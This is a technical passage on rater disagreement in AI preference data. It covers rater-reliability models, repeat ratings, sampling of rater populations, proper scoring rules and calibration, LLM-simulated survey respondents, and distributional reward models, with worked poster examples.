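Ten people judge many pairs of posters, each with one minimalist and one ornate design in random order. Seven of them prefer minimalist posters and pick them 90% of the time, and the other three pick the ornate ones 90% of the time. Suppose a reliability model with no ties starts from the majority label, as such models commonly do. It then nearly always treats the minimalist poster as the true winner, so it estimates an accuracy of about 0.9 for the seven and 0.1 for the three. The model would give someone who clicked at random 0.5, so it rates the three as less reliable than random clicking even though their choices reflect a consistent taste.

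The model also reverses the minority's votes. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, so each minority vote for an ornate poster counts as evidence for the minimalist one. When all ten people vote according to their taste, the estimated odds that the minimalist poster is truly better are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. If the developer instead weights each vote by reliability, as Huang and colleagues do when they measure agreement, the 70–30 vote becomes 95–5. The model would fit the same votes equally well if ornate posters were truly better and the seven people in the majority were the bad raters.

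Kohli found something similar in real data. On the 350 safety conversations, a Dawid–Skene model assigned more than 99% probability to a single true answer for 98% of them. It estimated that raters recognised a truly safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, so it treated "safe" votes as little better than guesses. With ten ratings per conversation, its labels were about 13 times further from the full vote shares than a simple count of the same ten votes. Kohli points out that this comparison assumes the full vote shares are the right target and cannot show that they are. They are the right target if the aim is to predict how a population will vote.

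### What a second rating can settle

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The two can look the same in a single round of votes. An 80–20 vote for A over B could mean that 80% of people always choose A and 20% always choose B, or that everyone prefers A but picks it only 80% of the time. If the same people vote again, all of them repeat their choice in the first case, but only 68% do in the second ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$).

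In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people re-judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. If people pick the answer they like less 20% of the time, every vote share moves towards 50%, so a population whose settled tastes divide 67–33 would vote 60–40. Repeat ratings let a developer estimate this effect and correct for it.

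Repeated questions also solve the problem of the ten poster raters. All ten would repeat about 82% of their choices, whichever style they like, whereas someone clicking at random would repeat 50%. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should behave around people, uses this idea. Every participant judges the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios again, and the researchers give more weight to people whose answers are consistent, instead of to people who agree with others. With 20 repeats, the standard error of a person's repeat rate is about 0.1, which is small enough to flag most random clickers but too large to rank careful raters.

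Someone who likes two posters equally will change sides half the time, so inconsistent ratings don't always mean the rater was careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many ratings have no stable preference behind them. In PRISM, where people rate answers on a slider from 1 to 100, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave no basis for a preference, and that in another 14 the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't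 show how common the problem is.

Removing inconsistent raters can shift the overall ratings as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such filtering produces a better reward model. A developer who filters raters should at least compare the vote shares before and after.

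### What written reasons add

Repeat ratings cannot show whether raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent. Asking raters for their reasons can reveal this difference and can also separate some errors from tastes. For example, a rater who rejects a poster because the date is missing has made a mistake if the date is there, but finding the colours cold is a matter of taste.

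*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses annotators' explanations to check their labels. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged in a second round whether the explanations were valid. A label counts as an error only if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation. The method requires a second round of work from every annotator, and people may defend a reason they made up after choosing. Still, it lets them correct themselves without having to agree with the majority.

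### Whose votes they are

A vote share depends on the population it describes. If 80% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer poster A, the overall share is 60% when the countries count equally and 72% when the first supplies four-fifths of the raters. Which share is right depends on whom the system is for, so collecting more data can't settle it.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. They matched the British and American samples to census data and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. Participants were paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, which comes to roughly £16,000 in total. The sample is still mostly white, Western and educated, and everyone speaks English.

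Kirk and colleagues also used the data to test how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly let a small group choose its favourite model, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of ten chose worse models more often than groups of 100. In the American data, the models chosen by 100 white people suited the whole population at least as well as those chosen by a representative group of 100, but they suited people who were not white less well. An average over the whole population would have hidden this difference. Even the most popular model was an American participant's top choice only 45% of the time when compared with up to three others.

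Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset with more votes per person and more people per prompt. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of their choices. This was expensive, since pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour. With ten raters, the standard error on any one vote share is still about 0.15, so the data are better for studying patterns across prompts than for measuring opinion on a single prompt.

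Existing surveys are a cheaper way to cover more countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. These preserved much of the difference between countries. In a test with five countries, a classifier could identify a person's country 78% of the time from the artificial data and 89% of the time from the original answers. But the people surveyed never saw the outputs being compared, so the comparisons reflect what a language model inferred from their stated values. Such data could be useful for moral or political questions, but it is a poor substitute for having people compare two posters themselves.

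Raters can only reveal preferences among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found wide variation in the values they wanted chatbot answers to express. The answers of 21 language models covered only 41% of that variation. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. In an experiment scored by an AI judge, models trained on comparisons of ordinary answers barely learned to express a chosen set of values, while those trained on the more varied answers beat the original model about 70–90% of the time. Varied answers also produce more disagreement among raters, so the rate of disagreement in such a dataset overstates how often people disagree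 about a system's ordinary output.

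## Testing a predicted distribution against human ratings

Once several people have rated each pair, a developer can check how well a model predicts the split in their opinions. It is best to choose the score before fitting any model. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different scores can rank two imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. A developer who chooses the score afterwards can therefore pick one that favours the new model.

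Accuracy is little help here because it only measures whether the predicted winner is correct. If 60% of people prefer poster A to poster B, predictions of 51%, 60% and 99% for A all count as correct. The scores below compare the predicted share for A, $q$, with the true vote share, $p$.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, from 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Pick a rater at random, and let $V$ be 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if the rater prefers B. The score is $(q-V)^2$, and lower is better. Since $V$ equals 1 with probability $p$, the average score is

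$$
\begin{aligned}
E(q-V)^2 &= p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \\
&= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest at $q = p$, so forecasting the true share gives the lowest average score. A score with this property is called strictly proper. With a 60–40 split, the average score is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.40 for a forecast of 1.

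Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. For the same pair, the absolute difference $|q-V|$ averages $0.6 - 0.2q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to predict the majority label.

The derivation also shows that one vote per pair is enough to train on. The slope of $(q-V)^2$ with respect to $q$ is $2(q-V)$. Its average is $2(q-p)$, exactly the slope of the squared distance from the true share. One random vote is therefore a noisy but unbiased training signal. The rater does have to be a random draw from the population for every pair, and the model needs enough data to average out the noise. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result: minimising a strictly proper score on single outcomes recovers the whole distribution of outcomes for each input. (This is also why the Brier score can serve as a reward for a language model that attaches probabilities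 to its answers.)

### Log score and distances

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. It is also strictly proper, and developers already use it as the loss when fitting the Bradley–Terry model. It penalizes near-certainty much more than the Brier score does. For the 60–40 pair, raising the forecast from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the average Brier score from 0.33 to 0.39 and the average log score from 0.98 to 1.85. A forecast of exactly 1 gets an infinite log score if even one person votes the other way, so researchers usually limit how extreme a forecast can be.

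Total variation distance compares two whole distributions. If $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the predicted and true shares of option $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

For two posters this is $|q-p|$. It is easy to interpret, since a distance of 0.1 means that 10% of the votes would have to move. But it needs many votes per pair. Suppose a pair splits 90–10 in favor of A and five people rate it. All five choose A 59% of the time, so a forecast of 100% has a smaller average distance from the observed share (0.100) than the correct forecast of 90% (0.118).

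For ordered ratings, such as one to five stars, total variation ignores how far apart the ratings are. Suppose 60% of people give a poster five stars and 40% give it four. One model predicts 60% fives and 40% threes, and another predicts 60% fives and 40% ones. Both have a total variation of 0.4, though the second is much further off. Wasserstein distance counts how far the votes have to move:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_q(k) - F_p(k)|$$

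Here $K$ is the number of rating levels, and $F(k)$ is the share of ratings at level $k$ or below. The distance is 0.4 for the first model and 1.2 for the second. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes total variation as the special case in which every move counts equally, which suits options with no natural order.

Wasserstein distance also needs many ratings per item, because it compares distributions. With only one rating per poster, a developer can use the continuous ranked probability score. On a star scale, this is the sum of the Brier scores for predicting whether the rating is at most one star, at most two, and so on. It is strictly proper and accounts for the order of the ratings.

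### Calibrated on average, useless item by item

A model is calibrated if A gets about 70% of the votes on the pairs where the model predicts 70%, and likewise for every other prediction. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It sorts the $N$ pairs into groups with similar predictions and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{q}_b - \bar{p}_b|$$

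Group $b$ has $n_b$ pairs, with an average prediction of $\bar{q}_b$ and an average vote share of $\bar{p}_b$.

Many papers use the majority label in place of the vote share, which penalises accurate forecasts. If every pair splits 60–40 and a model predicts exactly that, this method compares its 60% with a success rate of 100% and reports an error of 0.40. In Kohli's experiment on pairs of sentences, the choice between the two references changed which model had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Against majority labels, the model trained on majority labels had an ECE of 0.036 and the model trained on soft labels had 0.098. Against the votes of 100 people, the figures were 0.090 and 0.031.

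Even the better version can give a useless model a perfect score. If the two posters appear in random order, A gets half of all votes, so a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the same point about weather forecasts based only on the historical average for the date, which are calibrated by construction but often too vague. They argue that a forecaster should be as definite as possible while staying calibrated.

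The Brier score can be split to show both qualities. Against the true vote shares $p_i$, and ignoring small differences within groups,

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{q}_b-\bar{p}_b)^2 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b-\bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2
$$

The first term is calibration error. The second, called resolution, is how well the model separates pairs with different vote shares. The last is how much the vote shares vary, which no model can change.

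Suppose A gets 90% of the votes on half of the pairs and 10% on the other half. A model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of 0, but it has no resolution and its squared error is 0.16. Another model predicts 70% for the first half and 30% for the second. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.20, but its squared error is only 0.04. The second model's forecasts separate the two halves, so a simple correction that stretches them would make them perfect, while no correction can help the first model because it gives every pair the same forecast.

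### The floor set by few raters

A test set contains observed shares, not true ones. If $n$ people rate a pair and a share $S$ of them prefers A, the derivation above becomes

$$E(q-S)^2 = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$ when tested against the ratings of $n$ people, where $p$ is the true share who prefer one option. For a 60–40 pair, this is 0.048 with five raters and 0.0048 with 50.

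The floor makes percentage improvements misleading unless a developer subtracts it first. With five raters, a model that is off by 10 points on every such pair scores 0.058 on average, and a perfect model scores 0.048. Removing all the avoidable error would therefore lower the score by only 17%. The difference between two models' scores on the same votes is still unbiased, because the floor cancels. The average of $S(1-S)/(n-1)$ over all pairs is an unbiased estimate of the floor, provided every pair has at least two independent raters.

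### Recalibration against retraining

An overconfident model may need only a small correction after training. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a correction helps with judgements of cyberbullying. Five crowd workers labelled each of 106,618 Instagram comments as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The main tests used the 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level got more votes than any other. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these. The models had to predict how the votes split between mild, moderate and severe.

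The models had nearly the same accuracy. Two versions with the same design, one trained on majority labels and one on vote shares, scored 0.685 and 0.696 on accuracy weighted equally across the three levels. Their Brier scores, which here sum the squared errors for all three levels, differed more, at 0.294 and 0.155.

The researchers then corrected the predictions of the finished models. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by one number, which makes all its predictions less extreme. A more flexible one turns the predicted probabilities $q$ into new ones:

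$$q' = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log q + b)$$

$W$ holds nine weights and $b$ holds three constants, so the map has 12 parameters. Softmax turns the three results into probabilities that add up to 1. The maps were fitted on some comment threads and tested on others.

| Model | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
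| Same, with a map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Same, with a map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on vote shares, with a map fitted to vote shares | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated floor | 0.069 | 100% |

Recalibrating with a twelve-parameter map fitted to vote shares achieved about 95% of the improvement from retraining and recalibrating together. The recalibrated model also beat the model trained on vote shares without a map. Most of the improvement required no information about disagreement, since temperature scaling and the first map used only majority labels. The map fitted to votes did as well with one vote per comment as with all five (0.146 in both cases), as expected, since a single vote is an unbiased estimate of the vote share.

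Training on vote shares still had a small advantage. The advantage remained when the researchers repeated the training from five random starts, and when they hid one vote per comment from every model and scored the predictions against that vote.

The percentages depend on the estimated floor, which is probably too low. Bisharat and colleagues put observed shares into the variance formula, which understates the variance by about a fifth when there are five raters. Correcting this raises the floor to about 0.086 and makes every percentage somewhat larger, but doesn't change their order.

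The pattern partly held on two other datasets. Temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement for judgements of irony and 27% for abuse directed at chatbots. Training on vote shares raised these figures to 67% and 32%. The 12-parameter map did no better than temperature scaling on either dataset.

This does not always hold. In Kohli's data, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score only from 0.118 to 0.113, while training on soft labels lowered it to 0.079. The model was barely overconfident before scaling (the best temperature was about 1.05, where 1 means no change), so recalibration could do little to improve it. A developer can find out with little effort which case applies by fitting the temperature first.

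Recalibration also does little to help identify the items that divide people. In Kohli's test, temperature scaling helped as little as label smoothing. Bisharat and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty identified contested comments barely better than chance, and training on vote shares didn't help. But five votes give only a rough measure of how contested a comment is, so their test could have missed a real ability to identify such comments.

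A better pooled distribution also does not show who disagrees. In the irony data, men and women called about the same share of texts ironic, but their majorities differed on 26% of them. Training on vote shares improved the predictions for both groups by a similar small amount. Because the model gives one distribution per text, it still fitted men's votes better than women's, by almost exactly the same margin as before.

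### What this means for reward models

A resource-intensive method for predicting distributions should have to beat an ordinary reward model that has been recalibrated on the same votes. Beating the model before recalibration could mean only that the new method is less overconfident. Temperature scaling recalibrates a Bradley–Terry model by dividing every score gap by one number, which takes very few votes and almost no computing to fit.

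There is good reason to doubt that recalibration would do as well on preferences, though. "Mild" means roughly the same thing for every comment, and the workers had a rubric with an example of each level. When two workers disagreed, their labels were one level apart in 69% of cases. A recalibration map can learn such regularities, including how often a mild verdict comes with a few votes for moderate. "Poster A" has no such fixed meaning, so swapping the two posters should turn a prediction of 70% into 30%. That constraint leaves the map with only one adjustable parameter, a temperature.

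Temperature scaling moves every prediction towards or away from 50% without changing their order. Suppose a reward model trained on majority labels gives the winning poster the same probability in two pairs. In one pair, the losing poster has a misprinted title and gets 5% of the votes. In the other, the posters differ only in style and the loser gets 40%. Temperature scaling has to give both pairs the same predicted share. Predicting different shares requires a model that has learned from votes which differences people disagree about.

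Accurate prediction is also harder for a reward model than for a comment classifier, because training pushes the system towards outputs with unusually high scores, and a correction fitted on ordinary outputs may not hold for those. To check, a developer would need new votes on the trained system's outputs.

### Predicting opinion without new votes

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people think, so they might predict a split in opinion without any fitting. Surveys are a good test because hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question, which keeps sampling error low. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral choices and similar judgements, and tested 45 models. A model scores 100 for a perfect match and 0 if its prediction is as far from the human answers, in total variation, as a forecast that gives every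 option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

Newer models have probably improved on this. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, asked models to predict the answers to 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average total variation of 0.142, nearly 50% lower than the 0.271 for giving every answer equal probability. However, these questions were different and perhaps easier, and the survey dates from 2019, so the model may have seen the results.

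The accuracy of a predicted distribution depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. A developer can ask the model directly what percentage of people would give each answer, or have it play many respondents and count their answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In one family of models, this training reduced the error of stated percentages from 0.223 to 0.185 but raised the error of role-played answers from 0.274 to 0.427, because the role-played respondents became too alike. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that stated distributions were much closer to the human ones than single answers were.

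Models tend to do worst where people disagree most. Hu and colleagues found that assistant training helped on questions with broad agreement, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and training hurt on the most divided questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled out memorisation by registering GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before a survey in Baltimore began. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but ranked them poorly by how much answers varied (0.31). Sampling noise can't explain the poor ranking, because two random halves of the human respondents agreed almost perfectly on both rankings (0.98 and 0.92). The simulated answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people.

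A match can also be accidental. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how well one model's stated distributions matched their survey answers. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion there was spread nearly evenly over the options, and the model's forecasts happened to be flat too. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model would choose when answering as a member of the group. A good stated distribution therefore does not show that the model's own behaviour reflects the same spread.

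Fitting models to human data improves their predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, reports that Suh and colleagues trained models on survey data and reduced the Wasserstein gap by 38–54% compared with prompting. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model on artificial answers built to match the published averages and spreads of 63 experiments. On 15 other studies, the model's average error in effect size was 0.22, against 1.25 or more for leading general models. Researchers express effect sizes relative to the spread of answers, so a simulation with too little spread makes effects look far too large.

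Predicting one person's answers is much harder than predicting a population's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 14 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job, and asked for a probability for each possible answer to 68 questions about work. Under a proper scoring rule, every model scored worse than a forecast that ignored the profile and used how often other respondents gave each answer. A regression fitted to the same profiles beat that forecast by only 1%, so the profiles contained little information about the answers. The study is small and covers only work, but a developer who hopes to predict taste in posters from a user's age and job should run the same comparison first.

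## Reward models that output a distribution

Temperature scaling does not help a reward model identify which pairs of outputs divide people. Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that training on every vote made a model less confident in its predictions overall, but not much better at recognising these pairs. They trained Bradley–Terry models on either majority labels or all the votes, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where the raters agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average predicted share of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all the votes. On pairs that divided the raters, each model favoured one answer about as strongly as it did on pairs where they agreed.

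A distributional reward model gives each output a probability distribution over scores, so it can distinguish a poster that everybody finds decent from one that people either love or hate. The designs differ in which shapes the distribution can take and what data they need.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023. In the mean-and-variance version, the scores of output $a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. To predict a comparison, the model imagines drawing one score for each output and asks which is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

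$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The loss is the log score of the rater's choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With a gap of 1 between the means, the predicted vote is 76% if both standard deviations are 1, and 59% if both are 3. A Bradley–Terry model can predict a closer vote only by moving the scores together, whereas this model can also widen the distributions.

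The categorical version assigns a probability $p_i$ to each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. The chance of winning is the total probability of all the combinations in which $a$ scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_{i>j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

This version can represent a poster that people either love or hate, because its distribution can have two peaks. To keep training stable, Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spreading the probability out, so some of the spread may come from the bonus rather than the raters. Either version needs hardly more compute than an ordinary reward model, because the only change is that the last layer returns two or ten numbers instead of one.

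They first tried the method on artificial data in which each output is a number between 0 and 1. The utility equals the number if it is below 0.8, and is otherwise either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The models correctly learned wide distributions only for outputs above 0.8.

Their main experiment used the public dataset that combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. At first the mixture caused little confusion, because the prompts gave the criterion away: most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to get a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. (When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.) They then measured how much of the variation in scores the text of the answer explains:

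$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + E(\sigma^2)}$$

The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest $r^2$ on the mixture, so they detected the hidden criterion without data on which criterion each label used. But the categorical model also had an $r^2$ of 0.53 on harmlessness data alone, so a developer can compare values between datasets only when they come from the same kind of model. The relabelling also made the hidden context much stronger than it was in the original data.

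The spread helped identify harmful answers. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the safe answer, a refusal, but also a much wider distribution, because the article is good if judged on helpfulness but bad if judged on harmlessness. Ranking the answers by a low quantile, here the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below, put the refusal first.

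| Trained on the mixture | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The fall from 32.1% to 13.4% slightly overstates the benefit, since an ordinary reward model's rate was 25.1%. Using the low quantile still roughly halved that rate, and it lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. An ordinary model trained only on harmlessness did better on the jailbreaks, at 3.7%, but judged helpfulness no better than chance. These results come from testing how the reward models rank responses, and nobody trained a chatbot on the scores.

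### Learning quantiles from ratings

If people have rated outputs one at a time, a model can learn the distribution of ratings directly. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, does this by predicting a series of quantiles. To learn quantile $\tau$, the model predicts a value $q$ and pays a lopsided penalty for missing the actual rating $y$:

$$
\ell_\tau(y, q) =
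\begin{cases}
\tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\
(1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose six of ten people rate a poster 6 and the other four rate it 0. For $\tau = 0.1$, the penalty per point for predicting too high is nine times the penalty for predicting too low. The total penalty is $3.6 + 3q$ for any prediction $q$ between 0 and 6, so the best prediction is 0. For $\tau = 0.9$, the total is $32.4 - 5q$, so the best prediction is 6. The best prediction switches from 0 to 6 at $\tau = 0.4$, so a full set of quantiles shows that 40% of ratings are at 0 and the rest are at 6. In practice, a separate layer predicts each quantile, and the loss doesn't prevent the predicted 30th percentile from exceeding the 40th.

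Dorka's model predicts quantiles for several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then combines them. A small network reads the prompt and chooses weights $g_m$ that add up to 1, and each quantile of the final score is the weighted average of that quantile for the attributes:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. If everyone rates a poster 10 for legibility and 0 for originality, and the weights are equal, a mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 10. The formula gives 5 for every quantile, so the result has no spread. The final distribution can therefore show disagreement within an attribute, but not a conflict between attributes.

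On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, the quantile model reached 91.2. With the same base model, ArmoRM, which predicts one average rating per attribute and combines them in a similar way, reached 90.8, and a Bradley–Terry model reached 83.6. Most of the improvement came with ratings of separate attributes, and predicting quantiles added little. RewardBench uses only one score per answer, so it doesn't test whether the quantiles match the spread of people's ratings.

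### Predicting how many people choose each category

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, use six categories. An answer can be helpful, neutral or unhelpful, and also harmless or harmful. The model predicts the share of people who would put the answer in each category. Each category has a fixed score:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
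|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Unhelpful | −1 | −3 |

The usual loss for such a task is cross-entropy, the log score applied to several categories. Li and colleagues object that it doesn't account for how bad a mistake is. Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless and 10% find it neutral and harmless. Two models predict the 90% correctly, but one puts the other 10% in "unhelpful, harmless" and the other puts it in "unhelpful, harmful". Cross-entropy gives both predictions the same loss, since it depends only on the probability given to categories that people chose.

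They replace it with optimal transport, a form of the Wasserstein distance that weights the probability moved between two categories by the difference between their scores. The loss is $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$ for the first model and $0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.35$ for the second.

The method has two weaknesses that follow from its formulas. First, "unhelpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both score −1, so moving probability between them doesn't change the loss, and the model isn't trained to distinguish a useless answer from a dangerous one. Second, the loss needs many raters per answer. If each answer has one rater and opinion is split between two categories, the loss is proportional to the absolute difference between the forecast and the vote. This is not a proper scoring rule, so training pushes the model towards the majority's category.

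Li and colleagues got all their ratings, covering 24,000 answers, from a commercial language model simulating different people, so the experiments don't show how well the method predicts human opinion. They also reduced the predicted distribution to its average score before training a chatbot. An answer that everyone finds unhelpful but harmless therefore gets the same score, −1, as one that half the people find helpful and harmless and the other half find unhelpful and harmful.

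### One person judges both outputs

A more basic problem with distributional preference learning is that it models the two outputs' scores as independent, as if different people had rated them, even though one person judges both outputs in a real comparison.

In the three-poster example, sixty people value A at 6 and B at 1, and forty value A at 0 and B at 9. A model that had learned the true distribution of each poster's scores would give A a 60% chance of scoring 6 and B a 60% chance of scoring 1. A scores higher only if both happen, so a model that draws the two scores independently would predict that A beats B $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time. The actual figure is 60%. The prediction is wrong because independent draws include pairs of scores that nobody gave, such as low scores for both posters or high scores for both.

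Training on votes therefore won't lead the model to the true distributions, because other distributions predict the votes better. For the mean-and-variance model, one solution gives C a score of 0 with almost no spread, A a mean of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1, and B a mean of −25 with a standard deviation of 100. This predicts all three 60–40 votes correctly. But it makes A look a hundred times less divisive than B, although 40% of people value A at 0. It also still gives A the highest mean, although A has the lowest average utility. A mirror-image solution makes A the divisive poster and B the uncontroversial one. Predicting the votes well therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the right distributions.

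The error can also go the other way. For example, two ornate posters might be identical except for a misprint in the second. Half the raters like ornate posters and value the two at 9 and 8, while the other half dislike them and value the two at 3 and 2. Every rater prefers the first poster, but if the model draws each poster's value independently from the true distributions, it predicts that the first wins only 75% of the time, because a 3 drawn for the first can be compared with an 8 drawn for the second. To predict a unanimous vote, the model has to shrink the spread or exaggerate the effect of the misprint. How divisive an output seems therefore depends on which alternatives the raters compared it with.

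Adding a correlation $\rho$ to the formula, so that the denominator becomes $\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a \sigma_b}$, only partly fixes the problem. Given the true means and standard deviations for posters A and B, the mean-and-variance model predicts 45% of the vote for A if the draws are independent and 47% if they are perfectly negatively correlated. With normal distributions, it can't predict a majority for A, because A has the lower mean. A full fix requires modelling whole people, each with a score for every output. In the poster example, 60% of people would score A at 6 and B at 1, and 40% would score A at 0 and B at 9, which gives the correct 60% vote for A.

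Zhang and colleagues report that their mean-and-variance model, trained with a different loss, beat the independent-draws model they used as a baseline. Their distributional models were also better than ordinary reward models at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed. They were 16 percentage points more likely to rank a random pair with disagreement as more contested than a random pair with agreement. So a predicted spread can be informative even if the theory behind it is imperfect.

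Models trained on ratings of single outputs, such as Dorka's, do not have this problem during training. The problem arises if a developer uses their distributions to predict a vote, because separate ratings do not show whether the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

### Why comparisons do not determine the spread

Even if the draws were independent, votes alone could not determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues prove this for the mean-and-variance model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). The model's predictions stay the same if every mean rises by the same amount, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, scores of 6 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same vote as scores of 60 and 50 with standard deviations of 10. In a Bradley–Terry model, only adding the same amount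 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula fixes the amount of noise.

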